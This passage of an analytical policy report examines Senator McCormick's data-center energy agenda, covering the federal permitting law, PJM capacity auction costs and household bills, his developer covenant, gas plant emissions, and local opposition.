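The law does much of what two parts of McCormick's bill would do. It limits the scope and length of reviews under the Clean Water Act and NEPA, and it restricts lawsuits. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Johansson's *Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) lists five statutes that the law changes, none of which governs gas exports or reactor licenses. So the law seems to leave out the part of McCormick's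 bill that mainly serves exporters, as well as the part on nuclear power.

In other ways the law goes further than he proposed. It expands federal authority over where some interstate power lines go, and it makes data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, which McCormick had asked developers to do as part of his covenant. It also makes permits harder to revoke, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). McCormick's bill would have protected developers from judges, but Democrats and renewable energy companies also wanted protection from the Trump administration, which had been obstructing their projects.

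That helps explain why oil and gas companies, manufacturers, renewable energy developers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, all lobbied for the law. Whitehouse wanted more renewable energy, while Trump expects pipelines, mines and power plants. The law could lead to both, because a faster process helps any project developers apply to build. But federal agencies still decide which applications to approve.

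Many environmental groups thought the Democrats had made a bad trade. In MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), Jen Duggan, director of the Environmental Integrity Project, called the bill "a gift to some of the biggest polluters in America." She argued that more gas plants and pipelines would outweigh any benefit from renewable energy, and complained that Congress had held no public hearings. In *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*, Groetzinger (2026) objected on behalf of a conservation group that the law would make the administration's decisions on federal land harder to undo. The bill's protection for permits means that a future president may find it as hard to cancel a drilling permit as Trump would find it to cancel a wind farm's.

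Several tribes opposed the law because it weakens their right to be consulted about historic sites. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted no for that reason. Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of two Republicans who voted no, said the law favored data centers and industry over farmers whose land might lie in the path of a power line.

Other Democrats wanted to wait until January, when their party would control Congress and could write a better bill. Supporters answered that Trump wouldn't sign a version much different from this one. They had a point, because a Democratic Congress could have passed more help for solar and wind but would still have needed Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

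The provisions on power lines may matter most for AI, since much of the country's spare electricity is far from where companies want to build. After getting a permit, developers still have to design the line, buy the land and build it, so few lines that benefit from the law will carry power before 2030. Faster permits for gas plants could help sooner, but only for developers who have already secured turbines.

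McCormick may get even more of what he wanted on water reviews. The day before Trump signed the law, the Environmental Protection Agency released a rule that sharply limits states' power to review pipelines, mines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act. A later administration could try to reverse the rule, which is one reason McCormick wanted Congress to write such limits into law. His own bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. If he still wants easier gas exports and longer reactor licenses, he will have to reintroduce those provisions and find Democrats to support them.

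## Who bears the cost in bills, pollution and local disruption?

Customers across PJM's territory already pay more for electricity because of data centers, including some not yet built. McCormick says developers should cover these costs themselves, but he is relying mostly on their promises. The gas plants he promotes would also add a lot of pollution, and people living near them have limited power to refuse them.

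### From a forecast to a household bill

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available on the days of highest demand. It forecasts demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction for capacity, which is a plant's commitment to run when needed. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every plant roughly the price of the last offer it needs, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains. When PJM adds a planned data center to its forecast, it has to accept more expensive offers, and every plant gets the higher price, including those that have run for decades. Utilities pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

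In July 2026 PJM bought capacity for the year that begins in June 2028. The price reached the federal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Its reserve will be 14.7% instead of the 20% it wanted. PJM says this increases risk but won't necessarily lead to blackouts.

The capacity cost $16.4 billion. Joseph Bowring, whose firm is the independent monitor of PJM's market, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of that. He attributed $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions to data centers.

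For a household that accounts for two kilowatts of its utility's capacity, the July price comes to $237 a year, or about $20 a month ($325 × 365 days ÷ 1,000 × 2). At the price for the year that ended in May 2025, the same household's share was $21 a year. Most of that increase has already happened. Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania and other states, writing as the Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), calculated that the price rose about 833% in June 2025, and it has been above $325 since June 2026. The July auction therefore keeps bills high through May 2029 but doesn't raise them much further.

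Bills will vary because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026). Households will not pay the whole $6.3 billion, because businesses and data centers buy capacity too.

New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in July, although high prices are supposed to attract new plants. PJM calculated that without the price cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of its territory, and customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 extra megawatts. But that calculation uses the offers owners actually made, and more owners might have offered new plants if they had expected higher prices. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity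 Market* (2026), PJM has said that its market can't secure enough power because it guarantees a price for only one year.

McCormick has a point when he says the region needs more power plants. Customers are paying high prices, and almost all of that money goes to plants that already exist.

### A shrinking forecast

PJM also plans a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the roughly 6,800-megawatt gap, and wants the large users who caused the gap to pay for it. It aims to start on March 1, 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). But utilities have since lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts. If they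 are right, about nine-tenths of July's shortage came from demand that utilities no longer expect by then.

In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next annual auction, planned for December, until it took data centers out of the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026). Maryland's ratepayer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, had raised the problem in August. Its *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) mentions PJM's stricter vetting of large projects and a "worsening climate for local approvals of data centers". PJM had not publicly announced a delay by December 5. The price cap also covers the next auction, so a lower forecast would save customers money mainly if it ended the shortage and let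 the price fall below the cap.

The lower forecasts weaken the case for building quickly, but they cover only the next few years. In August, PJM still thought data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

### What the covenant asks for

McCormick addresses bills through the covenant, whose terms have changed. He listed three principles in his Pittsburgh op-ed, five in the City & State interview and four in the Manhattan Institute address.

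| | Pittsburgh op-ed, early 2026 | City & State, July 2026 | Manhattan Institute, July 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Pay for your own and support grid upgrades | Protect local rates or bring more energy than you use | Pay for your own power and transmission |
| Taxes | Never seek special breaks | Make the effect on the tax base clear | Stop seeking abatements |
| Land and water | Use the best cooling technology, respect protected land | Recycle cooling water in a closed loop | Cool efficiently, choose sites responsibly |
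| Local benefits | Hire locally, give schools and businesses AI training and compute | Hire locally, put a figure on any new school or road | Hire locally, support schools and businesses |
| Openness | "Always be transparent" | Be clear about taxes and local benefits | Disclose power, water, land, timelines and taxes early |

McCormick's demands for openness from developers became much stronger. By July 29 he wanted them to disclose their plans "while communities can still shape the agreement", which would rule out the secret land purchases he criticized in the same speech. His demands on electricity were weakest in the City & State interview, where a developer could satisfy him by protecting rates for people in the community. That would not protect customers elsewhere on the grid, who pay the same auction price.

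Pennsylvania already exempts data centers from at least some sales tax, and McCormick doesn't say whether a developer who claims the exemption would break the covenant. On water, he focuses on how data centers cool their equipment. But *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, cites studies which found that power plants use 75% to 92% of the water needed to run data centers on the public grid. Some gas plants avoid much of this water use by cooling with air, which the covenant doesn't require.

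### Who would enforce it?

In the July address, McCormick did not propose a law to enforce the covenant. He wanted communities and companies to negotiate it, and he called the President's Ratepayer Protection Pledge "a strong start". Google, Microsoft, Meta (where McCormick's wife is president) and other companies made that pledge at the White House on March 4, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bird and colleagues point out that the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

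Bowring told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. A data center that buys power from the grid can pay its whole bill and still raise the price for everyone else. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction. PJM's board chose a milder approach in a letter of January 16, 2026, which made it voluntary for data centers to bring new generation. Data centers that bring it get a faster grid connection, and in a shortage PJM can cut power first to those that don't.

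States could go further. In August PJM said the success of its one-time purchase depended on states protecting households from having costs shifted onto them. The Pennsylvania House has passed a bill that would make large data centers get much of their power from new clean sources in the state, but it has stalled in the state Senate. Governor Shapiro has some leverage without the bill, because he has said developers who want the state's help with permits should supply their own power and be open with communities. The federal permitting law that Trump signed in December makes data centers pay for grid upgrades, which are a separate cost from capacity.

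Before approving a project, a township can put some of the covenant into a contract that a court could enforce. This might work well for water, roads and local hiring. But no township can negotiate an auction price that covers 13 states, so the covenant is weakest on electricity bills, the cost that affects the most people.

### Developers who bring their own gas

*Bring Your Own Generation Isn't the Solution*, by Kohut and Regan for the environmental group PennFuture, argues that a developer who builds a private gas plant may still raise other people's bills, even though the developer stays out of the capacity auction. Private plants compete for the same gas as everyone else, which pushes up its price, and Pennsylvanians use gas for heating and for much of their electricity. Gas plants supplied about 46% of the capacity in PJM's July auction.

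The argument is sound, but Kohut and Regan don't estimate how large the increase would be. Using the fuel efficiency that Bird and colleagues assume, Homer City would burn about 0.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day if it ran nonstop. They cite an S&P Global forecast that data centers could raise American gas demand by up to six billion cubic feet a day by 2030, and this one plant would account for about a seventh of that. Drillers would produce more as prices rose, which would limit the rise but probably not prevent it. Making gas easier to export, as McCormick wants, would also push prices up.

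PennFuture also warns that a developer might build a gas plant and then never build the data center. Customers could end up paying to connect the plant to the grid. But they would also get several gigawatts of new supply in a region that is short of it, so this might be a good deal for them.

### How much the gas plants would emit

Bird and colleagues counted seven gas plants planned for data centers in Pennsylvania. Together, the plants would have 13.7 gigawatts of capacity and could release about 68 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Hurdle writes in *New power plants for data centers would significantly increase Pennsylvania’s climate pollution* that this would equal 24% of the state's total 2022 emissions. A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, declined to confirm the 68 million ton estimate. He told Hurdle that data centers accounted for half of the wind and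 solar capacity that customers contracted for in 2024.

The 68 million tons is a maximum. For plants that had applied for air permits, the researchers used the emissions in the permit documents, which are calculated as if each plant runs as much as the rules allow. For the other plants, they made their own estimates, assuming that each would run every hour of the year.

They also assumed that a plant would use simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat, unless its developer had said otherwise. Combined-cycle plants use that heat to generate more electricity. This assumption explains why Shippingport appears to be a bigger polluter than Homer City despite its smaller size:

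| | Capacity (MW) | Maximum emissions (million tons a year) | Tons per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homer City | 4,678 | 17.6 | 0.43 |
| Shippingport | 3,641 | 21.1 | 0.66 |

The 0.66 figure for Shippingport is the researchers' standard value for simple-cycle turbines. If the developers build the 2.5-gigawatt plant that McCormick toured in May with combined-cycle turbines, it would emit at most about 9.5 million tons a year, less than half the published estimate.

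Expected emissions would be lower still. A Bloomberg analysis found that gas plants for data centers could raise the American power industry's emissions by 20%, or by as much as a third if they ran flat out, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026). At the same ratio of expected to maximum emissions, the seven Pennsylvania plants would emit about 41 million tons. Some of them may never be built, since 43 of the 74 projects in the national study had not applied for an air permit by the end of April. But the study omits leaks from gas wells and pipelines, and mostly omits the data centers' backup generators.

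Even the lower figure is a large addition for one state. Homer City's developers say the new plant will emit about half as much as the old coal plant, but this can only be true per unit of electricity. The coal plant emitted 1.3 million tons in 2023, the year it closed, and the gas plant could emit more than 13 times that. It could also release about 3,600 tons a year of pollutants that damage health, such as soot and nitrogen oxides.

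### The comparison with fracking

McCormick likens the protests over Homer City to the campaign against fracking (breaking up shale with high-pressure fluid to release gas), and he considers that campaign's warnings mostly false. He can point out that cheap gas replaced much of the country's coal power, and that a gas plant emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity. The worst predictions about drinking water also haven't come true across the state.

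But some of the fears had a basis. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that fracking can contaminate drinking water in some circumstances, though it lacked the data to say how often. In 2023 University of Pittsburgh researchers published state-funded studies that linked living near gas wells to severe asthma attacks and to lymphoma in children, but found no link to childhood leukemia. Studies like these can't prove the wells caused the illnesses, but they make it hard to dismiss the early critics as mostly wrong.

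Homer City would also mean more fracking. Alex Bomstein, director of the Clean Air Council, another environmental group, told Hurdle that supplying the plant would take 250 new wells about every five years. The complaint about bills doesn't depend on a prediction like this one, because customers are already paying the higher capacity prices.

### Is China behind the opposition?

McCormick told City & State that China was to blame for much of the misinformation about data centers. In his July address he made the narrower claim that media from China and Russia were spreading warnings about higher bills and strained water supplies, even as Beijing made electricity cheaper for Chinese AI. He cited no investigation either time.

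The narrower claim could easily be true. China would gain if Americans stopped building data centers, and its state media often publicize American disputes. But to show that China is behind much of the misinformation, McCormick would need evidence of how many Americans saw this material and whether it changed their minds. One of the warnings he objects to is largely accurate, since PJM's market monitor says data centers have raised bills.

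Opposition to data centers has many American sources. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March, and at least nine states have considered bills to slow or limit construction. PennFuture wants a moratorium in Pennsylvania, as do many Democrats in the state legislature, some of whom want it to last as long as three years. Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor whom McCormick endorsed, supported data centers before calling for a pause.

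### Who gets to refuse?

In July, McCormick cited 74% local opposition to data centers without naming the poll. He can use the figure to judge how hard it will be to find sites, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of voters want a statewide ban, because people can object to a data center nearby and accept one in the next county.

Shapiro, who had courted the industry for two years, signed an executive order in August that he said would impose the "strictest guardrails in the nation". He argued that speculators had saturated the state with proposals. By the time he beat Garrity in November, both candidates had become more cautious about data centers.

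On November 30 McCormick told The Center Square, a news service, that the most important thing was for local leaders to decide. This is a reasonable objection to a statewide moratorium, which would also stop towns that want the jobs and tax revenue. But Pennsylvania courts have long held that a municipality can't use zoning to shut out a lawful business entirely, so local leaders may have less power to refuse than he suggests. Local control may also leave people in the next township with no vote in the decision, even though they breathe the same air.

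McCormick cited Homer City as a place where people are embracing data centers. Some are, but about 200 people came to a meeting in Indiana County in January to voice concerns about the gas plant. A farmer living less than ten miles from the site worried about water in an area that was already getting drought warnings. Three environmental groups have appealed the plant's air permit, which they say violates the Clean Air Act and the state constitution's guarantee of environmental rights.

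McCormick expects to be the top Republican on the Senate's energy committee from January, when Democrats take control. When The Center Square asked how he would advance his party's plans for more data centers in that role, he didn't answer directly.
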